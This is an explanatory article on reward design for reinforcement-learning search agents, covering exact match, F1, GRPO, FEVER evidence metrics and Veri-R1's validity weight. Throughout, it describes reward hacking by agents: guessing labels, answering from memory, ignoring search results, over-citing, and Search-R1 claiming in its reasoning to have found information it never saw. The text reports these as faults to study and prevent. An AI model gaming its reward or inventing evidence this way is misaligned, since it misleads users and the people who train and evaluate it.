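# Reward design for language model search agents: evidence rewards, validity weights and reward hacking

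## What is a search agent and how does a reward train it?

A search agent is a language model that looks things up before it answers. It reasons about a question, writes a query for a search engine, reads the passages that come back, and repeats these steps until it gives a final answer. Researchers train the model to do this with reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts, a program scores each one with a number called the reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

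The usual reward is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. An agent can therefore be rewarded for a correct answer that it guessed, recalled from earlier training, or reached by checking half of a statement and assuming the rest. To address this, researchers have tried rewards that also score the evidence an agent finds or cites, but agents can exploit some of those too.

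Search agents grew out of a simpler method, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software runs one search on the question and gives the model the results. One search is often not enough. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) points out that a question linking several facts may need a second query containing a name that only the first passage supplies.

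### One attempt, step by step

Most later work copies or compares itself with the system introduced in *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as the most widely adopted outcome-reward baseline.

The Search-R1 prompt instructs the model to reason each time it gets new information, then either search or answer. The model puts its reasoning, queries and answer between different tags so that software can tell them apart. When the model closes a query, generation pauses while the software sends the query to a search engine and pastes the top three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into the text. If the model produces neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts a line telling it to rethink. The complete attempt, called a rollout, ends when the model writes an answer or has used up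 its budget of four actions.

One published example asks for the city and state where the singer behind a women's perfume called Curious was born. A model trained without a search engine assumed the singer was Beyoncé and answered Houston. The Search-R1 agent searched for the perfume and got a passage naming Britney Spears, then searched for her birthplace and got McComb, Mississippi. It then had the full answer, but it ran a third search on the location of McComb before giving it. Jin and colleagues interpret the extra search as self-verification. It could as easily be confusion, since the agent had just written that it still needed to find out which city and state McComb, Mississippi was, but the reward is the same in either case.

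Training adjusts the model only on the text that the model wrote. The software masks the retrieved passages, because otherwise the model would also learn to imitate the Wikipedia text in them. Averaged over seven question-answering datasets, a model with 7 billion parameters answered 43.1% of questions correctly when trained with the mask and 34.3% when trained without it. Single-search RAG with a model of the same size answered 30.4% correctly.

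### Scoring the answer

Search-R1's reward is exact match. The agent receives 1 if its final answer is the same as the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The measure is older than search agents, and *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension dataset, used it while ignoring punctuation and articles.

Exact match gives no partial credit, so an agent that answers "McComb" to the perfume question gets 0, the same as one that answers "Houston". The common alternative is F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the agent's words that appear in the reference, and recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the agent's answer. The harmonic mean is twice their product divided by their sum. For "McComb", precision is 1 and recall is 1/2, so F1 is 2/3. "Houston" gets an F1 of 0. If a question has several acceptable answers, the agent's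 answer is scored against the one it matches best.

*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the field has moved from exact match to F1 as its near-standard reward. It is unclear whether this was a good change. In that paper, a 7-billion-parameter agent reached an average exact-match score of 0.422 after training on exact match and 0.391 after training on plain F1. Jayadas and colleagues got the opposite result with a 0.8-billion-parameter model. They compared exact match with two versions of F1, with three training runs each, and training on exact match came last every time, even when they measured the result by exact match.

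### From a reward to a change in the model

A reward of 1 is hard to interpret alone, because every rollout may earn it on an easy question and few may earn it on a hard one. Training algorithms therefore compare each reward with a baseline, and the result is called the advantage.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, takes its baseline from the model's other attempts at the same question. The model produces a group of rollouts, and each one gets

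advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose an agent tries the perfume question five times and gets it right twice. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.49. Each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.22 and each wrong one about −0.82. Training then raises the probability of the text the model wrote in the correct rollouts and lowers it in the wrong ones. Clipping limits the incentive to change these probabilities much in a single update, and a penalty discourages the model from moving far from a reference copy, usually the model before training.

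Every word in a rollout gets the same advantage. If one of the two correct rollouts contains a useless third search, training reinforces that search along with the useful ones.

If all five rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the question, whether all five were right or all five were wrong. This is why Jayadas and colleagues expected the choice between exact match and F1 to matter. A weak model rarely gives the exact answer, so exact match gives many groups five zeros, while F1 still scores a nearly correct answer above nonsense. Because of the division in the formula, doubling every reward in a group leaves the advantages unchanged, which matters for penalties.

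The main alternative, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict the reward, and uses that prediction as the baseline. Jin and colleagues, who used PPO by default, found that GRPO learned faster but its reward collapsed after many training steps, while PPO stayed stable.

### Claims, labels and gold evidence

In claim verification, the agent receives a statement instead of a question and must label it SUPPORT, REFUTE or NOT ENOUGH INFO (NEI). NEI is for claims that the evidence neither supports nor refutes. This three-label scheme comes from *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of 185,445 claims that annotators checked against Wikipedia. For supported and refuted claims, the annotators also recorded the sentences that justify the label, which are called gold evidence.

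Gold evidence often has several parts. One FEVER claim places the Rodney King riots in the most populous county in the USA. A sentence on one page puts the riots in Los Angeles County, and a sentence on another page gives that county's population rank. Neither sentence is enough alone, so a system must return both to get credit for its evidence.

With three labels, a random guess is right about a third of the time on a test set with equal numbers of each. The best baseline system that Thorne and colleagues built chose the right label for 50.91% of claims. Its accuracy fell to 31.87% when a SUPPORT or REFUTE verdict also needed correct evidence.

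*Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trained a search agent for this task. The agent can search up to three times, then answers with a label and a list of identifiers for the passages it relies on. A program can use the list to compare the agent's evidence with the gold evidence.

The comparison is easier to follow with an example. The one below is purely illustrative, and the bridge, the town and the engineer are all invented. The claim is: "The engineer who designed the Varn Bridge was born in Oslet and died before the bridge opened." The correct label is SUPPORT, and the gold evidence has three items:

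- **a**: a passage stating that the Varn Bridge opened in 1931 and that Marta Hellin designed it
- **b**: a passage stating that Hellin was born in Oslet
- **c**: a passage stating that Hellin died in 1929

An agent that finds a and b and assumes the rest will correctly answer SUPPORT. It would also answer SUPPORT if Hellin had died in 1940, and that answer would be wrong.

Now suppose the agent cites a and b together with two irrelevant passages, d and e. Three measures describe how well it did:

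- **Hit rate** (also called recall) is the share of the gold evidence that the agent cites. It cites two of three items, so the hit rate is 2/3, or 0.67.
- **Precision** is the share of the cited passages that belong to the gold evidence. Two of four do, so precision is 0.5.
- **Intersection over union** is the number of passages in both sets divided by the number in either. Two passages, a and b, are in both, and five, a to e, are in at least one, so the value is 2/5, or 0.4.

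| Passages cited | Hit rate | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| a, b | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| a, b, d, e | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| a, b, c | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a, b, c and six irrelevant passages | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

An agent can get a perfect hit rate by citing everything it retrieved, and perfect precision by citing only one safe passage. Intersection over union is lower for both strategies, though it gives them the same score in this example. He et al. use it as their evidence reward. They use the hit rate separately to set a validity weight, which reduces the reward for a correct label when the agent cites too little of the gold evidence.

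All three measures depend on the annotators. When Thorne and colleagues had experts search the whole of Wikipedia for every usable sentence, the regular annotators' selections covered only 72.36% of what the experts found. An agent can therefore lose points for citing a good passage. FEVER also has no gold evidence for NEI claims, so a hit rate can't be computed for them.

### Reward hacking and reward shaping

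Reward hacking means earning a high measured reward without doing what the designer wanted. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case from a boat-racing game. The designers rewarded the agent for collecting items as well as for winning, and it circled a small area, repeatedly collecting the same items without finishing the race.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. The paper distinguishes the true reward, which captures what the designer wants, from the proxy reward used in training. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. The paper also proves that, across all possible policies, including randomised ones, a proxy is safe from hacking only if it or the true reward is constant, and a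 constant reward cannot distinguish good behaviour from bad.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a reward for the final answer that ignores the steps behind it encourages models to guess, invent reasoning or misuse tools. This problem remains even though a program can check the answer, which makes correct-answer rewards look safer than most proxies. In the Varn Bridge example, the agent gets the same outcome reward for answering SUPPORT whether or not it ever saw passage c. An agent that learns to skip the passage can then give wrong answers on other claims, where the unread passage contains different evidence.

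To close the gap, a designer can add terms to the reward. Broadly, any such addition is called reward shaping, whether it is meant to speed up learning or to steer behaviour. (Potential-based shaping is stricter and allows only terms that leave the best policy unchanged.) The format reward is a simple example. A query with broken tags never reaches the search engine, so Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, gave a small reward to rollouts with a wrong answer but correct structure. This raised average exact match from 0.303 to 0.389 for a 3-billion-parameter base model trained with PPO.

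Yang and colleagues warn that each term added to a reward gives the model another way to exploit it, and that a sparse reward is harder to hack because it has fewer parts. A reward for evidence is one such term.

### Why retrieval is easy to fake

Some tools, such as code execution, leave visible traces of their use. The output of a calculation usually becomes the answer, and a mistake produces a wrong value or an error message. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that retrieval works less directly. A retrieved passage affects the answer only through the model's reading and reasoning, and the transcript does not show whether it had any effect.

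A transcript may not show whether an agent used a passage it retrieved. Suppose one agent reads passage b and learns where Hellin was born, while another already knows the birthplace from its earlier training, runs the same search and ignores the result. Both transcripts can have the same queries, passages, label and reward. A citation doesn't show whether the agent used the passage either, because the second agent can also list b as evidence.

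Ma and colleagues call this tool-call hacking, where the agent earns the format and answer rewards while its reasoning does not depend on what the tools return. Detecting it requires an intervention, such as changing a passage's content and checking whether the answer changes. An incomplete corpus can also reveal answers that did not come from retrieval. Zhao and colleagues found 3,321 training questions whose gold evidence was not fully present in the Wikipedia copy their agents searched, and the Search-R1 agent answered about half of them correctly at least once.

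## How can an agent be right without evidence?

Claim verification makes guessing unusually profitable, because there are only three labels and a label reward ignores how the agent chose one.

### What a guess earns

When the three labels are equally common, an agent that guesses at random or always answers NEI earns the reward a third of the time. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), which describes a competition on the FEVER dataset, notes that always answering NEI still scores 33.33% even when the rules also require evidence, because only the other two labels need it.

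A blind guess at a free-text answer almost never succeeds. If a guess at the perfume singer's birthplace is right one time in a thousand, a group of five guesses contains a correct one about 0.5% of the time. Nearly every group scores five zeros, so GRPO has no training signal. But when the answer is one of three labels, five random guesses include both right and wrong ones 86% of the time. Training then reinforces the lucky rollouts, including all the reasoning in them.

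If the guesses are random, these updates roughly cancel out over many claims. A more serious problem arises when one rollout searches for evidence on a SUPPORT claim, finds too little and answers NEI, while another guesses SUPPORT. The guess earns 1 and the honest answer earns 0. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), which examines science benchmarks, conjectures that the same incentive exists wherever only the final answer counts, since guessing and then checking the guess always beats giving up.

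Some free-text questions also list their possible answers. One asks which of two magazines, Jewish Currents or Card Player, is progressive, so a guess is right half the time. In *Search-R1, Re-examined*, Su (2026) retrained Search-R1 and found a rollout that earned the reward on this question after its reasoning had broken down into fragments of many languages and computer code. The same training run contained 88 correct answers of this kind.

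### Answering from memory

A label-only reward gives 1 to an agent that reads all three gold passages for the Varn Bridge claim and answers SUPPORT. It gives the same reward to an agent that answers SUPPORT without searching because it read about Marta Hellin in its original training data.

Memory goes some way on real claims. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, gave five open models claims with no evidence and asked whether each was true. On a balanced sample from FEVEROUS, a dataset of Wikipedia claims, the models were right 61% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. With the gold evidence in front of them they reached 76% to 82%. Larger models may remember much more. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026), GPT-4.1 averaged 84.0 out of 100 across nine datasets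 without searching, while the much smaller Phi-4-mini averaged 76.5 with retrieval. (The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks true claims against false ones.)

One remedy is to remove questions that the model can already answer. *DeepResearcher* (2025), which trained a search agent on the live web, sampled ten answers to each question from the untrained model and dropped the question if any of them contained the right answer. This filter would not work for claims. A model choosing among three labels at random would pick the right one at least once in ten tries 98% of the time, so the filter would discard nearly the whole dataset.

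Even after a long search, an agent's answer may have come from memory. *FORT-Searcher* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran an agent on several sets of search questions and recorded when the correct answer first appeared. On the OpenSeeker set, successful runs made 50.2 searches on average, yet the answer first appeared around round 2.5. In 20% of those runs, the model named the answer before any retrieved text contained it.

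### Reading the claim's wording

An agent that has no information about the bridge can still guess from the claim's wording. In FEVER, claims that contain a negation are usually labelled REFUTE. The Varn Bridge claim contains none, so an agent relying on this cue would lean towards SUPPORT and receive a reward of 1. If the claim said that the engineer "did not live to see the bridge open" instead of "died before the bridge opened", the agent would lean towards REFUTE, although the meaning is the same.

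This problem is older than search agents. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019), Schuster, Shah and colleagues trained the language model BERT to label FEVER claims without showing it any evidence. It got 61.7% right, compared with 33.3% for chance, and was only about 8 points behind a leading system that read the evidence. The annotators had made false claims by altering true ones, often by adding a negation. Of the training claims containing "did not", 83% were labelled REFUTE.

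Schuster and colleagues also tested whether world knowledge explained the result. They trained a simpler claim-only classifier twice, once with word representations learned from a large body of text and once with random ones. Accuracy was 57.3% with the learned representations and 54.1% with the random ones, so most of the advantage over chance did not come from world knowledge. They then wrote new claims and evidence so that each claim appeared once with supporting evidence and once with refuting evidence, which meant the claim's wording no longer predicted the label. Three classifiers that read evidence had scored 81% to 86% on the original SUPPORT and REFUTE claims, but they scored 56% to 59% on the new pairs, where chance is 50%.

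*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports almost the same claim-only accuracy for a later model, RoBERTa, which scored 61.5% without evidence and 88.9% with it. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) still finds the shortcut. Its FEVER model that could see the claim reached about 84%, but tended to keep its original label when the evidence was swapped for evidence supporting a different one.

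All of these were classifiers trained on labelled examples, and none could search. But a label reward is computed from the same labels, so an agent trained on it can learn the same habit. On FEVER, an agent that matched the 2019 classifier would earn 0.617 per claim without searching, nearly twice what it would earn by guessing. Training would favour searching only if it earned more than that.

The strength of this shortcut depends on the dataset. In *FEVEROUS* (2021), a claim-only classifier scored 0.58, barely above the 0.56 from always giving the most common label. He and colleagues trained Veri-R1 on FEVEROUS and another dataset, EX-FEVER, and kept FEVER for testing, so wording was probably a weak cue in at least part of their training data. The classifier's low score also suggests that the models tested by Bernardelle and colleagues relied more on memory than on wording for their FEVEROUS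 scores.

Evidence can also reveal the label. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022) reports that word overlap between claim and evidence in FEVER is 69% for supported claims, 59% for refuted ones and 54% for those labeled "not enough information" (NEI). An agent could therefore do fairly well by noticing shared words. NEI examples are a particular problem because dataset builders have to invent evidence for them. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026), a simple word-frequency classifier learned from NEI examples that had placeholder text instead of evidence. It scored 1.000 on similar examples and 0.000 when the NEI claims came with relevant but insufficient passages.

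### Checking one part of three

An agent that checks only Hellin's birthplace and answers SUPPORT also earns a reward of 1. He et al. use this kind of partial check as their example of a shortcut.

A simple model shows how much the skipped checks matter. Suppose the three labels are equally common and every claim has three parts. In a REFUTE claim one part is false, and in an NEI claim one part has no evidence either way. The agent checks some parts at random and answers SUPPORT unless it finds a problem.

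| Parts checked | SUPPORT claims right | REFUTE and NEI claims right | Average label reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 100% | 33% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 100% | 67% | 0.78 |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

On average, the label reward favours complete checking over this shortcut, but only because of REFUTE and NEI claims. On a SUPPORT claim, a rollout that takes the shortcut gets the same reward and advantage as one that checks every part. An agent that runs out of searches after confirming two parts should also answer SUPPORT, since in this model it will be right 60% of the time.

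The problem is milder in question answering. Deng and colleagues describe questions in which one clue is enough to identify the answer, so the agent can ignore the rest. This wastes a training question meant to teach long searches, but the answer is still correct, whereas any unchecked part of a claim can change its label.

### Searching and ignoring the results

Tool-call hacking, in which the agent searches but does not rely on the results, also earns 1 on the bridge claim. An agent that does this can also fabricate evidence. *SOAR* (2026) documents Search-R1 inventing a missing piece of evidence and still reaching the correct answer, which would earn the full reward.

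One way to see whether an agent depends on its search results is to take them away. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, did this in October 2026 with 257 questions from Natural Questions (NQ) and 300 from HotpotQA, whose questions link several facts. They removed every passage containing the answer from a Wikipedia index, so an agent could be right only from memory. Ordinary search tools return their best matches even when none is relevant. Here the tool could refuse instead, in one of five ways:

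- a bare code meaning "no result"
- an empty list
- an explanation that the search had found nothing reliable
- the explanation plus advice to try another query or answer "unknown"
- the usual passages under a low-confidence warning

The table shows, for six of the seven agents, the share of these unanswerable questions on which each agent abstained, with the ordinary tool and with the explained refusal.

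| Agent | NQ, ordinary | NQ, refusal | HotpotQA, ordinary | HotpotQA, refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.2% | 90.7% | 12.3% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.4% | 99.6% | 41.3% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6% | 34.2% | 40.7% | 80.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4% | 2.7% | 2.0% | 4.7% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 0.7% |

The seventh agent, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, went from 4.7% to 7.4% on NQ. The wording mattered for the two Qwen3 models and Haiku. On average, they abstained 29.2% of the time with the low-confidence warning, 79.5% with the bare code and 92.5% with the advice to answer "unknown". Even that advice raised Search-R1's abstention to only about 5%.

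Search-R1 reacted to refusals by searching more and then answering anyway. In 72% of its wrong attempts after an explained refusal, it claimed in its reasoning to have found information it had never seen. In one case, after receiving four refusals and no passages, it wrote that it had "found out" who the father of Laertes was.

The comparison can't establish that the exact-match reward, which never rewards "unknown", made Search-R1 ignore the refusals, because Search-R1 differs from the Qwen3 agents in several other ways. It is built on an older model, Qwen2.5-7B. It used its own prompt, while the other agents' prompt included an instruction to write "unknown" if they could not answer. It also received three passages per search instead of five, through a different tool format. The experiment did not include the natural control, Qwen2.5-7B without the search training. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5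 also ignored the refusals, and they were right from memory on 39% of the questions, so they too would often have earned a reward for correct answers.

*EchoSpec* (2026) tested one model, Qwen2.5-7B, before and after Search-R1 training. Before training, the model abstained on 47% of questions whose evidence had been deleted. Within 100 steps, that fell to between 3% and 14%. This links the drop to the training, but the data may have contributed as well as the reward, because all the training questions had answers.

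The best evidence about the reward itself comes from medicine. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) trained copies of one 7-billion-parameter search agent with different rewards. Rewarding only correct answers raised average accuracy on four medical benchmarks from 69.6% to 74.6%, but it also raised the share of statements not supported by citations from 16.5% to 31.8%. Another reward credited a correct answer only when the citations supported the agent's statements, and included some smaller terms. It reached 75.1% accuracy and cut the share of unsupported statements to 4.7%. Removing only the terms that checked citations raised that share to 28.5%.

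When the retrieved passages were then replaced with passages for unrelated questions, the agent trained only on correct answers lost 5.2 points of accuracy, and the one trained with the citation check lost 16.6. The first agent evidently got most of its answers from somewhere other than the passages.

### Other ways to game the reward

Scoring evidence prevents some of these shortcuts but can create others. If a reward checks only whether some cited passage supports a statement, an agent can cite many passages to raise the chance that one does. Chen and colleagues penalized the agent for each search partly to prevent this. Removing the penalty raised the share of unsupported statements from 4.7% to 5.8%, so over-citing was a small problem in their setup.

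Pointless searching is easier to produce. Su trained agents with a search tool that always returned nothing. In one run, searches per question rose from about 1.1 to 3.2, because useless searches did not reduce the reward. When the tool returned random passages, which made answers worse, the agents stopped searching within about 150 steps.

Agents can also learn to avoid answering, or to stop searching as soon as several sources repeat the same false claim. For each of these behaviours, the table lists the feature of the reward, or of the training data behind it, that explains why the behaviour earns a high reward.

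| Behaviour | What permits it |
|---|---|
| Guessing a label | There are few labels, and a wrong one costs no more than abstaining |
| Always answering NEI | NEI earns label credit without evidence |
| Answering from memory | The reward is the same with or without a search |
| Reading cues in the wording | Certain phrases predict the label in the training data |
| Checking part of a claim | The label earns full credit however little evidence the agent cites |
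| Ignoring search results (tool-call hacking) | The reward does not test whether the answer depends on them |
| Inventing evidence | Nothing compares the agent's reasoning with the retrieved text |
| Over-citing | Extra citations cost nothing |
| Pointless searching | Searches are free or earn a bonus |
| Refusing to answer | No answer costs no more than a wrong one, or wrong answers carry a large penalty |
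| Stopping at repeated false claims | Training questions never reward searching past them |

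## How does a validity weight change the reward?

Veri-R1's validity weight makes the credit for a correct label depend on how much of the gold evidence the agent cites.

### The formula

He and colleagues compute the reward as

reward = label reward × w + evidence reward + format reward

The label reward is 2 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The evidence reward is the intersection over union of the cited and gold evidence, so it lies between 0 and 1. The format reward is 1 if the rollout follows every formatting rule and 0 otherwise. The validity weight, w, depends on the true label and the hit rate:

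| True label | Gold evidence cited | w |
|---|---|---|
| SUPPORT or REFUTE | All of it | 1 |
| SUPPORT or REFUTE | More than half, but not all | 0.5 |
| SUPPORT or REFUTE | Half or less | 0 |
| NEI | Any amount, including none | 1 |

The most an agent can earn is 4.

He and colleagues set the label reward at 2 because they consider label accuracy the most important quality in a verifier. They added the evidence reward to guard against labels that are right by chance. They compute it as intersection over union, so that only an agent that cites exactly the gold evidence gets the maximum. The format reward keeps the output readable for the scoring program. One of its rules forbids the model from writing its own block of search results, which discourages the crudest way of inventing evidence.

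The weight is meant to address partial checking. Full credit requires all the gold evidence, but giving no credit for anything less would leave many rollouts with no label reward, so He and colleagues give half credit above a hit rate of 50%. They call this the natural midpoint and argue that an agent with more than half of the evidence has captured most of the reasoning. That argument is weak for a claim with several parts. In the Varn Bridge example, an agent with passages a and b has most of the evidence, but the missing passage could still make the claim false. Half credit is easier to defend as a way to keep some training signal.

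NEI claims are exempt because, He and colleagues explain, they often have no explicit evidence, or only partly relevant facts.

### What the weight does to one claim

The Varn Bridge claim is a SUPPORT claim with three gold passages, a, b and c. Assuming correct formatting, these are the rewards for five possible rollouts:

| Label given | Passages cited | Reward without w | Reward with w |
|---|---|---|---|
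| Right | None | 3 | 1 |
| Right | a | 3.33 | 1.33 |
| Right | a, b | 3.67 | 2.67 |
| Right | a, b, c | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong | a, b, c | 2 | 2 |

Without the weight, a lucky guess with no evidence earns three quarters of the maximum reward, and each gold passage adds only 0.33. The weight leaves the first passage at 0.33 but raises the second and third to 1.33 each, so the agent has four times as much to gain from the searches that a partial check would skip.

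GRPO compares rollouts with each other, so the weight's effect on training depends on which rollouts are in the group. Suppose a group contains four of these rollouts, leaving out the one that cites a and b. The weight lowers the mean reward from 3.08 to 2.08 and raises the standard deviation from 0.72 to 1.16.

| Label given | Passages cited | Advantage without w | Advantage with w |
|---|---|---|---|
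| Right | None | −0.12 | −0.93 |
| Right | a | +0.35 | −0.64 |
| Right | a, b, c | +1.27 | +1.65 |
| Wrong | a, b, c | −1.50 | −0.07 |

The second row is the partial check. Without the weight, training makes it more likely. With the weight, training makes it less likely.

The last row shows a side effect on rollouts that find all the evidence but give the wrong label. Their advantage rises from the lowest in the group to almost zero, and they now rank above a correct label backed by one passage. This ranking fits poorly with the view that label accuracy matters most, but GRPO gives every word in a rollout the same advantage, so a large negative value would also discourage the three good searches. The fully correct rollout still has a much higher advantage, so training favours the right label when the agent has the evidence.

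The weight can also stop the label from affecting how rollouts are compared. Suppose no rollout in a group cites more than one gold passage. Two rollouts cite a and two cite nothing, and in each pair one label is right and one is wrong. The rewards are 1.33, 1.33, 1 and 1. The two rollouts that cite a each have an advantage of +1 and the other two have −1, whatever their labels. Training on this group teaches the agent to find evidence but not to judge claims. Without the separate evidence reward, all four rewards would be equal and the agent would learn nothing from the group.

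### Multiplying instead of adding

A designer could instead add a bonus for good evidence. *SmartSnap* (2025) trains agents to collect proof that they have completed a task. It gives a small reward, such as 0.5, for relevant evidence and a penalty otherwise, and adds this to its other reward terms.

If Veri-R1 used a similar bonus and penalty instead of the weight, an answer with no evidence would earn 2.5 if the label were right and 0.5 if it were wrong, which is still a difference of 2. Raising the bonus would give the agent a stronger reason to search but would not change this difference, so an agent whose searches had failed would still do best by guessing the most likely label. Multiplying the label credit by w makes the difference 2w, which is zero for a SUPPORT or REFUTE claim when the agent has cited half the evidence or less.

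Multiplying the label reward by a validity weight makes the signal sparser, because the label reward counts only when the agent gets both the evidence and the label right. Adding the two rewards instead lets the agent learn about evidence and labels separately.

*OpenFC* (2026) trains a fact-checking agent with GRPO-style advantages and also uses multiplication, but it multiplies each advantage by a weight set by the claim's true label: 1 for supported and refuted claims, 1.2 for claims with conflicting evidence and 1.5 for NEI. All rollouts for a claim share the same true label, so the weight changes the size of the update but not the rollouts' ranking. Veri-R1's weight can differ between rollouts for the same claim, so it can change their ranking.

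A validity weight can also change which policy is best, and this is deliberate. Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, which is useful when the original reward describes the goal correctly and the agent only needs help reaching it. A label-only reward doesn't describe the goal correctly, because answering from memory can be the best policy under it, and potential-based shaping would keep it that way.

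### The 2018 FEVER score

Withholding credit for a verdict without evidence is older than search agents. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* ranked competitors by the evidence rule that Thorne and colleagues had introduced, and called the result the FEVER score. A correct SUPPORT or REFUTE verdict scored 0 if its evidence was incomplete, while a correct NEI verdict needed no evidence. Under this rule, a SUPPORT verdict on the bridge claim would score 0 with passages a and b, and 1 with all three passages.

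Without its half credit, Veri-R1's weight w would apply almost the same rule as FEVER, except in how it treats alternative evidence. Many FEVER claims have several evidence sets, and a system has to return only one complete set. Veri-R1's formula has a single gold set. If that set combined two passages that each proved the claim independently, an agent that cited only one would have a hit rate of 0.5 and, without the half credit, would lose the whole label reward.

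The data filter used by He and colleagues should make such cases less common. They gave GPT-4o each claim with enough information to judge it, and kept the claim only if the model chose the right label and exactly the gold evidence. About 70% of claims passed. The filter matters more with the weight, because an annotation error can then make the agent lose its label reward as well as part of its evidence reward.

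Errors in the data can also raise the agent's reward. In their source data, for example, He and colleagues found the faulty claim that Jennifer Garner grew up in the city where the Elk and Kanawha rivers meet. One gold passage describes Garner's career, and another places Charleston, West Virginia, at the meeting of the rivers, but neither mentions that Garner grew up in Charleston. If such a claim stayed in the training data labelled SUPPORT, an agent that cited both passages would have a hit rate of 1 and earn full credit for a conclusion that the evidence does not establish.

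### When half credit is possible

Half credit is possible only for claims with at least three gold items, because it requires a hit rate above 50% but below 100%. With one gold item, the hit rate can only be 0% or 100%. With two, it can also be 50%, which is not enough.

| Gold items | Numbers cited that earn half credit |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | None |
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 or 4 |

For claims with one or two evidence items, the validity weight w is as strict as the FEVER score. With two items, an agent that gives the right label earns 1.5 if it cites one item and 4 if it cites both, so the reward still has the sparsity that half credit was supposed to reduce.

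How often this happens depends on the dataset. Veri-R1 trained on *FEVEROUS* and *EX-FEVER* (2023), not on FEVER, where only 16.82% of claims require combining several sentences. FEVEROUS averages 1.4 sentences and 3.3 table cells of evidence per claim, so half credit should be possible for many of its claims. EX-FEVER contains claims that link facts from several documents. If a claim links two documents and has one gold passage in each, the agent gets either full credit or none. Veri-R1 also groups every three sentences into one retrievable passage, so two gold sentences that are close together may count as one item.

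REFUTE claims tend to need fewer items. In *FEVEROUS*, annotators had to verify every part of a claim to support it, but needed evidence against only one part to refute it. Suppose Marta Hellin had died in 1940, after the bridge opened. Passage a and a passage giving the date of death would then be enough to refute the claim, and half credit would be impossible. If an agent also checked the birthplace correctly and cited passage b, which the verdict did not need, its hit rate would still be 1, but its intersection over union would fall to 2/3 and its reward from 4 to 3.67.

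### Citing everything

Irrelevant citations don't lower the hit rate. A Veri-R1 agent can search three times and receives three passages each time, so it can cite up to nine. If these include a, b and c, citing all nine gives an intersection over union of 3/9 and a weight of 1. With the right label, the agent gets a reward of 3.33, compared with 2.67 if it cites only a and b.

The weight creates this incentive. Without it, citing a and b earns 3.67 and citing all nine still earns 3.33, so the more precise agent earns more.

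The agent must choose whether to cite a passage without being told whether it is gold. Suppose it correctly cites a and b, gives the right label, and could also cite another passage that may be c. If that passage is c, adding it brings the reward to 4 with or without the weight. If the passage is irrelevant, adding it reduces intersection over union from 2/3 to 1/2, which lowers the reward by 0.17. Without the weight, a correct addition raises the reward by only 0.33, so adding the passage raises the expected reward if the chance that it is c exceeds one in three. With the weight, a correct addition raises the reward by 1.33, so the chance only has to exceed one in nine.

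Citing all nine passages is riskier. If c is not among them, the agent gets a reward of 2.2 instead of the 2.67 it would have got for citing only a and b. Citing all nine gives a higher average reward if the chance that c is among them is above 41%.

Over-citing can bring the partial check back. An agent can read a and b, assume the rest, and cite every passage it received in case one of them is c. It gets full label credit without having read c. Perfect citing still earns 0.67 more, so an agent that can recognise the gold passages has a reason to cite only those. The incentive to over-cite is strongest for an agent that can't recognise them.

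There is some evidence that training reduced over-citing. He and colleagues report two accuracy measures, only one of which allows extra citations. On FEVER, the gap between the two fell from 28 points to 7 for their Qwen model.

The FEVER score limited the number of citations to prevent over-citing. *Combining Fact Extraction and Verification with Neural Semantic Matching Networks* (Nie, Chen and Bansal, 2018) gives the limit as five sentences and explains that five were enough to settle every claim in the hidden test set. A published copy of the scoring code, *scorer.py*, checks only the first five citations by default.

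A limit on the number of sentences still lets the agent return as many as the limit allows. The competition's second- and third-placed teams found complete evidence for 83% and 85% of the claims that needed it, but only 22% and 24% of the sentences they returned were gold. About that share would be expected from systems that return five sentences when one is usually needed. Papelo, a more selective team, came fourth. Of the sentences it returned, 92% were gold, but it found complete evidence for only 50% of the claims.

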